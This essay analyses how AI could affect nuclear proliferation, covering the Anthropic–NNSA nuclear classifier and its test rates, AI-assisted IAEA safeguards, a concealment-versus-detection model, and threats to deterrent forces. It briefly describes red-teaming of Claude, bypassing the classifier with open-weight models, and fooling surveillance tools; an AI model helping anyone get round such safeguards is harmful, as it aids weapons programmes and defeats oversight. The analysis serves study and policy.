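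The most detailed public figures concern a filter that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it, and then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about making a weapon. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company used the list to train a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. By August 2025 the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

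Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons.

| Result on invented prompts | Rate |
|---|---:|
| Weapons queries that the classifier caught | 94.8% |
| Harmless queries that it flagged by mistake | 0% |
| All queries that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

These rates imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were weapons queries, since the classifier's only errors were weapons queries it missed. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. With so few, even a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate could have produced no false alarms. Dangerous queries are also much rarer in real traffic than they were in the test. If one nuclear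 conversation in a thousand were dangerous, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false alarms for each dangerous conversation caught.

The classifier raised some false alarms once it was running. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was there. Anthropic says the classifier has performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

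Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the exercise "security theater". In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The Nth Country Experiment gives good reason to doubt this, because Dobson and Selden never saw the secrets either, and they arrived at a design that experts thought would work. A model might likewise help someone combine public facts that are harmless on their own. But Khlaaf's criticism does identify a gap in the evidence, since the error rates measure how well Anthropic can spot a dangerous question, not how useful Claude's answer would have been.

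The NNSA may know whether a current model would have shortened the Nth Country Experiment from three years to three months, or misled its physicists, but outsiders can't check because much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported many tests on biological weapons but no results from nuclear testing, which Anthropic left to the government. The list of warning signs is not public either. The experiment itself is hard to use as a benchmark because censors removed its reading list and most of the technical findings. American law treats weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, including what the experiment's three physicists worked out in a library.

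### Why developers worry more about biology

Developers have generally given biological weapons more attention than nuclear ones. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI closely tracked the dangers of biological and chemical weapons and required safeguards once a model passed a set level of capability. It put nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower-priority group for further research. Anthropic's policy that year covered all of these weapons together, but its published tests focused on biology.

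The main reason is that a small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large one, and an infection can spread by itself, but nobody can grow enriched uranium. Someone with good instructions and a modest laboratory might therefore get much further towards a biological weapon than towards a nuclear one.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, point out that AI needs large amounts of relevant data to be useful, and that biotechnology companies already store the genomes of pathogens in digital form. Much of the equivalent information about nuclear weapons is secret. The study, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, surveyed and interviewed experts about the next five to ten years. It concluded that AI is so far changing weapons of mass destruction gradually, and that in the nuclear field it does more to make work efficient than to make weapons accessible. The experts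 were judging the AI of 2024 and 2025, so they may have underestimated how quickly it would improve.

The ranking is sensible for a company worried about what a few of its customers might do. It is less useful for judging proliferation, because a government has resources that a terrorist group lacks and may be able to get the uranium. A government could also avoid the classifier by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, on its own computers, where Anthropic and the NNSA would not see how it was used.

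### Would an adviser be enough?

In Allison and Herzog's worst case, the leading models could rival a team of weapons designers within a few years. They think models may guide inexperienced staff through the work and help with enrichment and reprocessing, where most of the difficulty lies. A first bomb requires no new science, so a model would not have to produce original ideas to be useful.

Montgomery is more sceptical in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that technologies such as AI and 3D printing "do not independently help or hinder proliferation", and that earlier advances did not either. Allison and Herzog think his doubts about whether states can absorb new technology apply more to hardware than to AI, which is already widely used.

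The two sides are partly discussing different steps. Allison and Herzog are right that a government will have little trouble adopting a chatbot. Libya's technicians could have used one on the first day. But Montgomery's doubt is about the next step, when the technicians must use the advice to build a plant and keep it running for months without a breakdown. Libya had a human adviser for about a decade and didn't manage that. A model could have repeated its explanations as often as needed and covered more subjects than he did, but it could not have felt a bearing vibrate or noticed a technician skipping a step. For now, Montgomery's argument is stronger for states that have money but few engineers.

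States with plenty of engineers would find AI advice easier to use but need it less. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that know how to produce fissile material and have chosen not to build a bomb. A model would not give such a country a reason to build one, but it might save the country some time if it changed its mind, which could matter if it hoped to finish before anyone bombed its plants.

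Existing nuclear powers may gain the most from language models. Dennis reports that an American laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only around 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. A model trained on a laboratory's secret records could help beginners learn faster and preserve some of what older designers know. It could also draw on data from past explosions. Between 10 and 30% of American nuclear tests checked the predictions of computer simulations, and a newcomer has no such record to check an AI's predictions against. This advantage would help more with enlarging and improving an arsenal than with building a crude first bomb, which Dobson and Selden believed would be credible without a test.

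Unlike an advanced state, a terrorist group has few experts, so it might gain a good deal from a model's advice, but it can't build an enrichment plant and would have to steal or buy fissile material. Selden said after the attacks of September 2001 that a terrorist group could make a bomb if it was technically skilled and had a lot of resources. Few groups have had both the skill and the resources. AI might also help with the theft, and Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, warn that criminals could use it to forge certificates or trick employees. Guarding the world's stocks of fissile material therefore remains a better defence against nuclear terrorism than any change a developer can make to a chatbot.

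### If AI did the work itself

Besides giving advice, strong AI might design the equipment, control the machine tools, run the plant and correct its own mistakes, so that few people would need to acquire the skills. Allison and Herzog leave this possibility out. Their study covers AI as a tool for human designers, even in its most extreme version, and excludes systems that pursue goals of their own.

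Such an AI would weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot effectively store or transfer by impersonal means alone. A trained AI model does not fit this definition well, because anyone who has the file can copy it, even though no one can read its weights as instructions. A machine that had learned to run a difficult process could take only an afternoon to pass on everything it had learned. By contrast, Dennis describes physicists in the 1930s who had to bring in a graduate of the inventor's laboratory to get a particle accelerator working.

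The first such machine could learn general skills in civilian factories, but for the secret parts of a weapons programme it would need either a nuclear state's records or practice on real equipment. Practice takes time and uses up parts, and mistakes with fissile material waste a new programme's scarcest resource. Robots would also have to become as dependable as the software that controls them. The first country to try this might save less time than it hoped.

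Its customers could save much more. Dennis doubted that Libya could ever have run a complete weapons complex bought from Khan, and thought it would have depended on its supplier for every skill involved. A future smuggler could sell a trained AI system with those skills alongside the equipment, so the buyer would not need to keep a team of foreign engineers. The buyer would still need uranium and physical equipment, such as the centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya that Western governments diverted in October 2003.

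## Hiding a weapons programme and finding one: a model of the contest

Western governments knew which ship to stop in October 2003 because American and British intelligence had penetrated A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Inspectors had missed Libya's secret work for two decades. A government that wants a bomb has to hide its programme, usually for years, from inspectors, satellites, spies and any of its own staff who might talk. AI could help with both hiding and detection, so its effect on proliferation depends on which improves faster.

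### How secret programmes come to light

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. By its count, about 275 inspectors regularly do this work. If a plant's records don't match what the inspectors count there, the agency asks the government to explain. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency can also repeat the count, sometimes with part of the plant shut down, or request access that inspectors don't normally have. These checks are good at catching someone who takes uranium from a declared plant, but they can't find a plant the government never declared.

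Environmental samples can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and laboratories check the wipes for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA gained access to three undeclared sites in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked Varamin, Turquzabad and another site, Lavisan-Shian, to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The samples were good evidence, but inspectors had to know where to look, and they took the samples more than fifteen years after the programme ended.

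Inspectors have often learned where to look from someone else. An Iranian opposition group in exile publicly named the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first went there the following February. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which recommends the IAEA as a model for controlling AI chips, nonetheless credits the agency's monitoring with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plants. In Iraq, a defector's account in 1991 helped lead inspectors to enrichment equipment that earlier inspections had missed.

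Tips can also be false. In March 2003 the IAEA revealed that some documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that the agency checks outside information thoroughly before relying on it, sometimes with no more than "google searches and common sense".

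Satellite images help test such claims. The IAEA acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. Analysts compare pictures of the same place at different times and look for new buildings, digging or mining. Steam from a cooling tower can help them estimate how much nuclear material a plant is using or producing. Satellites can't see inside a mountain, but they may detect trucks going in and out.

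Trade records are another source of evidence, because a country that can't make specialised equipment has to buy it. Smugglers use front companies and false papers, but their goods still pass through ordinary ports and leave ordinary shipping documents.

Even with all these methods, the IAEA can rule out secret work in fewer than half the states it monitors. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of an article by the agency, reports that 137 states had both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61 it could say this only of declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared work. Most of those 61 have probably done nothing wrong, but ruling out a secret programme takes a long time.

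### What AI adds to the search

The best public test on trade data is a two-year project by two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS). *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports that the analysts first searched for goods on export-control lists, but customs categories are so broad that searches for sensitive equipment also return many harmless shipments. The analysts then started from companies already known to have bought nuclear goods illegally, identified those companies' foreign suppliers, and looked for other customers in the same country with similar buying habits.

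Software made this practical on a large scale. In a study of more than four million records, machine learning produced 50 new leads. Automating the data preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped the analysts find twice as many potentially high-risk companies as they had by hand. These methods identified at least ten companies and organisations that the US government added to an export-control list during the project.

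Those ten are the strongest part of the result, because officials outside the project also thought them worth restricting. A lead only justifies a closer look, and even a place on an American list does not prove that a company was supplying a bomb programme. The method starts from known smugglers, so it could miss a new network that shares no suppliers with them. Arterburn and colleagues suggest that in future "it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection". That seems far too hopeful, because a country that makes its own centrifuges, as Iran does, leaves much less trace in shipping records.

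AI tools for reviewing surveillance video are further along, and inspectors in the European Union have begun to use one. Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, has cameras in power stations and fuel plants, and its inspectors in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of footage. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that a new tool can cut the number of events they must review by hand from 700 in six months to 11. The figures come from the Centre, which also built the tool.

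Nuclear plants differ too much for a single model to work at all of them. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a surveillance tool that trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. The tool combines a general image-recognition model with a small classifier, which an inspector trains by labelling examples. The inspectorates then tested the tool themselves.

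The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters. The centre's tests can support this for ordinary events, such as someone moving a fuel container. They are weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, because the footage presumably contains few if any real attempts to divert material. Someone who knew the tool was in use might also try to make a theft look like the events it ignores. Even so, an inspector with 11 events to review can study each one far more carefully than an inspector with 700.

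Other tools are at an earlier stage. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one during a training exercise. The tool searched surveillance images for objects overnight, and participants saw the results on the last day. They liked being able to search with typed descriptions, but their approval is weak evidence that the tool works. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022), researchers built a virtual reprocessing plant and trained a model to detect when someone was diverting material from it. The results were encouraging, but one of the researchers doubted that anyone would use the method soon.

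The IAEA also collects scientific papers, news and government records from the web, and has built prototype tools that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by the stage of nuclear production they concern. An analyst could use these tools to find a paper that doesn't fit what a government has declared. Analysts already did this work without AI, but there is now more material than they can read.

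### False alarms, unexplained answers and locked gates

Secret weapons programmes are so rare that even an accurate tool would raise mostly false alarms. If a tool examined each of the 1,300 sites the IAEA visited in 2024 once a month, and wrongly raised an alarm 1% of the time, it would produce about 156 false alarms a year. In most years there would be no real programme to find. Developers can reduce false alarms only by accepting a greater risk of missing a real case (Kim 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*). Governments would probably disagree about who should choose the balance.

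Real training examples are also scarce. Few countries have built secret enrichment plants, and most pictures from inside declared ones are confidential. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore made artificial images of uranium containers, as *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes. Kim warns that a model trained on such images can learn the wrong features. For example, it might rely on something in the background and then fail in a real plant.

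Inspectors also need to give reasons for their suspicions, because the IAEA's board could hardly refer a state to the Security Council over a high computer-generated score that nobody could explain. Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 considered this problem, and also that language models tend to invent plausible answers. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) concluded that AI was already useful for reviewing footage and choosing which documents to read first, but that it could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. It suggested smaller, simpler models for many tasks because people can check them more easily. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory took a similar approach with a search tool that shows the analyst the documents behind each answer.

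AI can also produce false evidence. Parada and colleagues worry that a state could forge satellite images to hide its own work or to incriminate a rival. Governments altered pictures long before AI. A Swedish state agency, for example, once used trees and fields to cover a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs. The IAEA has some protection because it can buy pictures of the same place from several companies, and a forger would have to alter all of them in the same way. Fake documents and news reports are easier to make and harder to check against an independent source.

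Software can't get inspectors into a site when a government refuses them access, as Iran did at the Isfahan tunnels. Lost access is also hard to make up for later. According to Georgia Tech, once inspectors lose their cameras and seals, they lose the unbroken record of where the material has been. AI might help them reconstruct part of it from satellite images and plant records, but it can't replace the missing footage.

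States that do cooperate might object to more AI monitoring. Kim notes that many countries without nuclear weapons already find the NPT unfair, because it lets five states keep the bomb. AI monitoring that applied only to states without nuclear weapons would add to that complaint.

### Turning the contest into numbers

In Allison and Herzog's mathematical model, P(t) is a state's ability to conceal a weapons programme after t years, and D(t) is the world's ability to detect one. They call the difference, P(t) − D(t), the Relative Advantage Index. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. These values reflect the common view that detection is well ahead today.

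Concealment improves smoothly, because companies keep developing the technology behind it for ordinary customers. Allison and Herzog include 3D printing and better simulation software as well as AI, since each could let a state work with fewer conspicuous buildings, purchases or tests. The curve rises quickly, slows down and levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The letter g is the growth rate. The slow case uses 0.23 a year, which means doubling about every three years, as 3D printing has. The medium case uses 0.33, which means doubling about every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its o3 model. The fast case uses 1.19, which means doubling about every seven months, because some AI abilities have been improving that quickly.

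Detection improves in steps, to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven, because governments and inspectorates tend to upgrade only occasionally. The index then determines the chance that the world detects a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The 0.1 means that even a very well-hidden programme has a 10% chance of being found. Elsewhere the article prints this formula with the sign reversed, which would make programmes easier to find as hiding improved. The article's results match the version above.

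In the formula, the chance of catching a programme changes sharply with the gap between detection and concealment. It is about 98% when detection is 10 points ahead, 55% when the two are level, and about 12% when concealment is 10 points ahead. The date on which concealment overtakes detection therefore matters most.

Allison and Herzog assume that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get R, the expected number of undetected attempts. They then calculate the chance of at least one as 1 − e^(−R), which treats the attempts as independent. An R of 0.40, for example, means a 33% chance.

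They also test a large detection programme, with bigger upgrades in years one, three and six that raise detection to 82, and sensors that better distinguish real programmes from false alarms. In another version, better hiding leads more states to try. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| AI growth | Ordinary upgrades | Large detection programme | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large programme, more states tempted |
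|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (under 1%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (under 1%) |
| Medium | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Fast | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

### Why the detection programme fails in the fast case

The large programme nearly eliminates the risk when AI grows slowly and halves it when AI grows at medium speed. It barely reduces the risk when AI grows fast, because it starts too late and stops growing while it is still too small.

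With ordinary upgrades, concealment overtakes detection after about 1.07 years and stays ahead for the remaining 8.9. About 90% of attempts in that period escape detection, so the expected number of escapes is 8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The upgrade programme's first upgrade raises detection to 62 in year one, but concealment passes that level after about 1.41 years. The second upgrade, in year three, raises detection only to 72, when concealment has already reached about 105. The whole programme delays the crossing by four months and lowers the expected number of escapes to 0.39.

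Spending the money sooner would not help much. If all three upgrades arrived in year one, concealment would still overtake detection after two years, and the expected number would be about 0.36. In this model, concealment rises towards 120 and detection never gets above 82, so concealment will overtake detection unless the ten years end first.

In the slow case, concealment is still just below detection when the ten years end, at almost 80 against 82. By Allison and Herzog's own equations, it would overtake detection about four months later unless someone upgraded detection again. They treat the crossing as if it never happens, but the programme has postponed it beyond the period they measured.

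The large programme makes more difference when easy hiding tempts extra states to try. In this version, the rate of attempts starts to climb steeply as concealment's lead nears 40 points, and it can reach four times the normal rate. With ordinary upgrades, the lead in the fast case grows to more than 60 points, so the rate gets close to that maximum. The large programme holds the lead to around 40 points for most of the decade, which keeps the rate at about two and a half times normal. It still catches few of the states that try, but the expected number falls from 1.44 to 0.90 because fewer states try. The settings printed in the article give about 1.34 instead of 1.44.

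### How far to trust the model

Allison and Herzog say their model is a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. They chose most of its numbers because the values seemed plausible, and nobody has measured a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme on a scale from 0 to 120.

Even the model's best-sourced number, the slope of the detection formula, is doubtful. Allison and Herzog set it to match the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of catching significant diversions of nuclear material. But at the starting index of −30, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99%, which falls to 90% only when detection's lead has shrunk to about five points. The IAEA's goal also concerns material that it already monitors, while Allison and Herzog extend it to secret enrichment plants, which are much harder to find. The model may therefore overstate the chance of detection at the beginning.

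The model uses a guess that each of about ten advanced countries has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives about 0.05 attempts a year in total. As a check, Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts exposed between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. The count omits Libya and, more seriously for a study of undetected programmes, any programme that nobody found. If the true rate were twice as high, the expected number of undetected attempts would double in every case. The chance of at least one would rise by less, for example from 33% to about 55% in the fast case with ordinary upgrades.

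A larger problem is that, in the model, faster AI progress speeds up hiding but not detection. Ordinary detection upgrades come in the same years and are the same size whether AI doubles every three years or every seven months. Allison and Herzog's reason is that inspectorates adopt new tools slowly, and promising software can sit unused for years while officials test it and argue about sovereignty and secrecy. But intelligence agencies also look for secret programmes, and they can move faster than the IAEA. Euratom is already installing an AI tool. There is no publicly known case of a state using AI to hide an enrichment plant, although a successful one would be secret.

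The fast case also assumes that hiding improves as quickly as AI does. Doubling an AI model's ability at some task doesn't make a centrifuge plant half as visible, because the state still has to dig the tunnels, bring in equipment and supply electricity. The ceiling of 120 is meant to represent these physical limits, but it still lets concealment end far above detection. AI may help the state much more with weaponisation, which outsiders struggle to see anyway. A lower ceiling for enrichment would be easier to defend, and detection might then stay ahead even if AI advanced very quickly.

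The model also allows only one chance to detect each programme, when it begins. Real programmes last for years, and the people involved can talk or make mistakes at any time. The model therefore underestimates the chance of detecting a long programme, though a late discovery is of little use if the state already has a bomb.

Allison and Herzog tested how much their results depend on the settings they chose. Raising the ceiling on concealment from 120 to 140 adds about 15% to the risk in the fast case. The strength of temptation matters more, since raising it from its lowest to its highest setting more than doubles the expected number of undetected attempts. Changing the slopes of the curves has little effect.

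The article claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast case, but this does not follow from its equations. In the formula, the change cuts the share of well-hidden attempts that escape detection from 90% to 85%, which lowers the risk by about 6%. The appendix gives a more believable figure, that reducing the minimum from 25% to 5% would raise the risk by about a quarter. Wider environmental sampling could still be worth paying for, but the model supports it much less than the article claims.

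Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the model leaves out politics. Alliances, regional rivalries and domestic pressures all affect whether a state wants a bomb, and one country's attempt can provoke another's, so attempts are not really independent. Allison and Herzog therefore recommend security assurances and limits on the spread of dangerous AI models as well as better detection. In the fast case, they expect the assurances and limits to achieve more than new sensors. The model can support this only in part, because it cannot calculate how much a promise of protection would reduce the rate of attempts.

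It also counts detecting a programme as a success, although North Korea built a bomb after inspectors caught its false declaration.

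## Whether AI could make existing nuclear arsenals vulnerable

A country with nuclear weapons must keep enough of them out of a rival's reach so that it can retaliate. The radar satellites and image-sorting software that might reveal a secret enrichment plant could also help the rival find missile trucks and submarines.

Strategists use the term "splendid first strike" for an attack that leaves the victim with nothing to fire back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could make one possible. An attacker could destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply. It would probably try all three together, because success in one could make up for failures in another.

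### Submarines

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the United States, Russia, China and France keep some or most of theirs there. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but modern submarines are very quiet and shipping is making the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

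AI could pick a submarine's faint sound out of the background noise and combine it with other clues, such as the way a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large groups of satellites to help. Some would use radar to look for wakes on the surface, and others would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and could find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it once it was found, but most of today's drones lack the endurance.

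Most recent studies doubt that AI will soon make missile submarines vulnerable. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI analysis of sonar recordings offered a real, though gradual, improvement. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the same sensors and drones can also protect missile submarines, and he expects them to help the submarines' owner more than they hurt it. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard the surrounding waters.

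Others think submarines will no longer be able to hide. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that hiding them might become an insuperable task. David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's, also expects submarines to lose the ability to move unseen. Stefanick, by contrast, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. The disagreement already matters because navies are ordering submarines they will still be using in the 2050s.

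Chinese defence researchers said in 2025 that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that this was a bluff. Even if the figure is right, the system relies partly on sonar buoys dropped by helicopters. The buoys cover a small area, so its operators would first have to know roughly where to send the helicopters.

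Cote (2019) argues that a submarine's ability to hide also depends on who owns it, who is hunting it and where. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home. Navies can also use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, and Clark and Walton want American crews to rely more on jamming and deception.

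### Missiles on trucks and in silos

Russia and China put some of their long-range missiles on trucks. The trucks spend most of peacetime in known garrisons, but in a crisis they would scatter along roads and hide in tunnels or forests. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI could search the rest. Photographs of Chinese launchers in Beijing parades could also help AI recognize them.

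A recent sighting greatly reduces the area an attacker has to hit. A truck that can drive 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres ten minutes after a satellite loses sight of it, and within about 1,250 after twenty. In most public studies, the attacker has a limited supply of nuclear warheads and bombards the whole area with them. Halving the delay would cut the number of warheads needed by about three-quarters.

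An arsenal's owner has cheap ways to respond. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or move the real ones faster. It could also attack the satellites, though that might start the war it fears. Moving under cloud hides the trucks from cameras but not from radar. AI may also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

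Silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are. Thick concrete protects them from anything but a nearly direct hit. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. AI-designed guidance could make such an attack more accurate, but silos have been vulnerable in theory for over forty years. Countries that have them rely on launching the missiles before they are hit, or on building more silos than an enemy can spare the warheads to attack.

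More accurate missiles could change the politics of a first strike. Pimpale estimates that they could let attackers use much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands. If a leader believed that estimate, one of the moral objections to striking first would be weaker.

### The order to fire

A country's leaders also need to learn of an attack and send orders to its forces. The American system for doing so has more than 150 parts, including radars, aircraft, bunkers and satellites that detect the heat of missile launches. AI won't help an attacker much against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground, because the attacker may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are.

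Cyberattacks are a more plausible danger. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and an attacker might use such flaws to blind a warning system or delay an order. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their owner recovered. The attacker would also struggle to test its software, because a trial run on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes.

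Some countries have prepared for the loss of their government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that event. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Winter-Levy describes as a way to retaliate automatically. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, however, most accounts say it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff didn't respond, and experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Either way, an attacker couldn't assume that destroying Moscow would prevent a reply.

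### Shooting down what is left

An attacker with good missile defences wouldn't need its first strike to destroy every enemy weapon. A missile fired from Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and reaches the United States in less than 30 minutes. The United States has 44 interceptors against such missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor's chance is independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

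AI could predict a missile's path faster, help tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. But developers would have to train the software on data about enemy decoys, and the enemy could spoil that data with misleading missile tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors.

A country facing better missile defences could also bypass them. Hypersonic missiles change course in flight, and weapons in low orbit can arrive from unexpected directions. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon believes it did so partly because it was worried about American missile defence. He adds that a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. This would be very dangerous for everyone, since someone would have to guard a bomb in a hostile country for years without losing it or setting it off.

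### The odds of a perfect strike

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one nuclear weapon can still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcome of each attack is independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. If the country also has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each, there is about a 41% chance that at least one submarine survives.

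| Target | Chance of destroying each | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 launchers | 99% | 18% |
| 100 launchers | 99% | 63% |
| 200 launchers | 99% | 87% |
| 5 submarines | 90% | 41% |
| 100 launchers and 5 submarines | 99% and 90% | 78% |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 100, an attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. Small arsenals are far easier to eliminate, so AI would endanger North Korea's long before it endangered Russia's.

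These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the command system would violate that assumption, because it could stop every launcher and submarine at once. If it had a 50% chance of blocking all orders until the attack was over, the chance that the victim could fire anything would fall from 78% to 39%. The attacker would lose much of that advantage if the victim's submarines could fire without new orders.

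Shared failures can hurt the attacker as well. Suppose it tracks all 100 launchers with one AI system. There is a 99% chance that the system works perfectly and the attacker destroys every launcher, and a 1% chance that decoys fool the system completely and all 100 survive. The average number of survivors is still one, but the attacker's leaders would have to decide whether to risk their country's destruction, and they couldn't be sure that the true chance of failure wasn't 10% or 30%.

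Fearon's case against a disarming strike depends largely on uncertainty about whether it would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. AI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on guesses about the enemy. Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data well enough may be impossible for any computer. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a leader who can't verify the odds of success already has good reason not to attack.

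Lalwani asks what a U.S. president would do if an AI system gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not act. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union, but its arsenal was then too small for this to be clear evidence of restraint.

### What a large lead might change

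Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, believes that the high cost of defending against nuclear missiles has protected arsenals more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can outbuild the defender. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The leader could then afford thousands of ground-based interceptors, about 100,000 more in space, and enough satellites to watch the oceans and roads. Pimpale estimates that a country could do this within two to five years of gaining a big enough lead.

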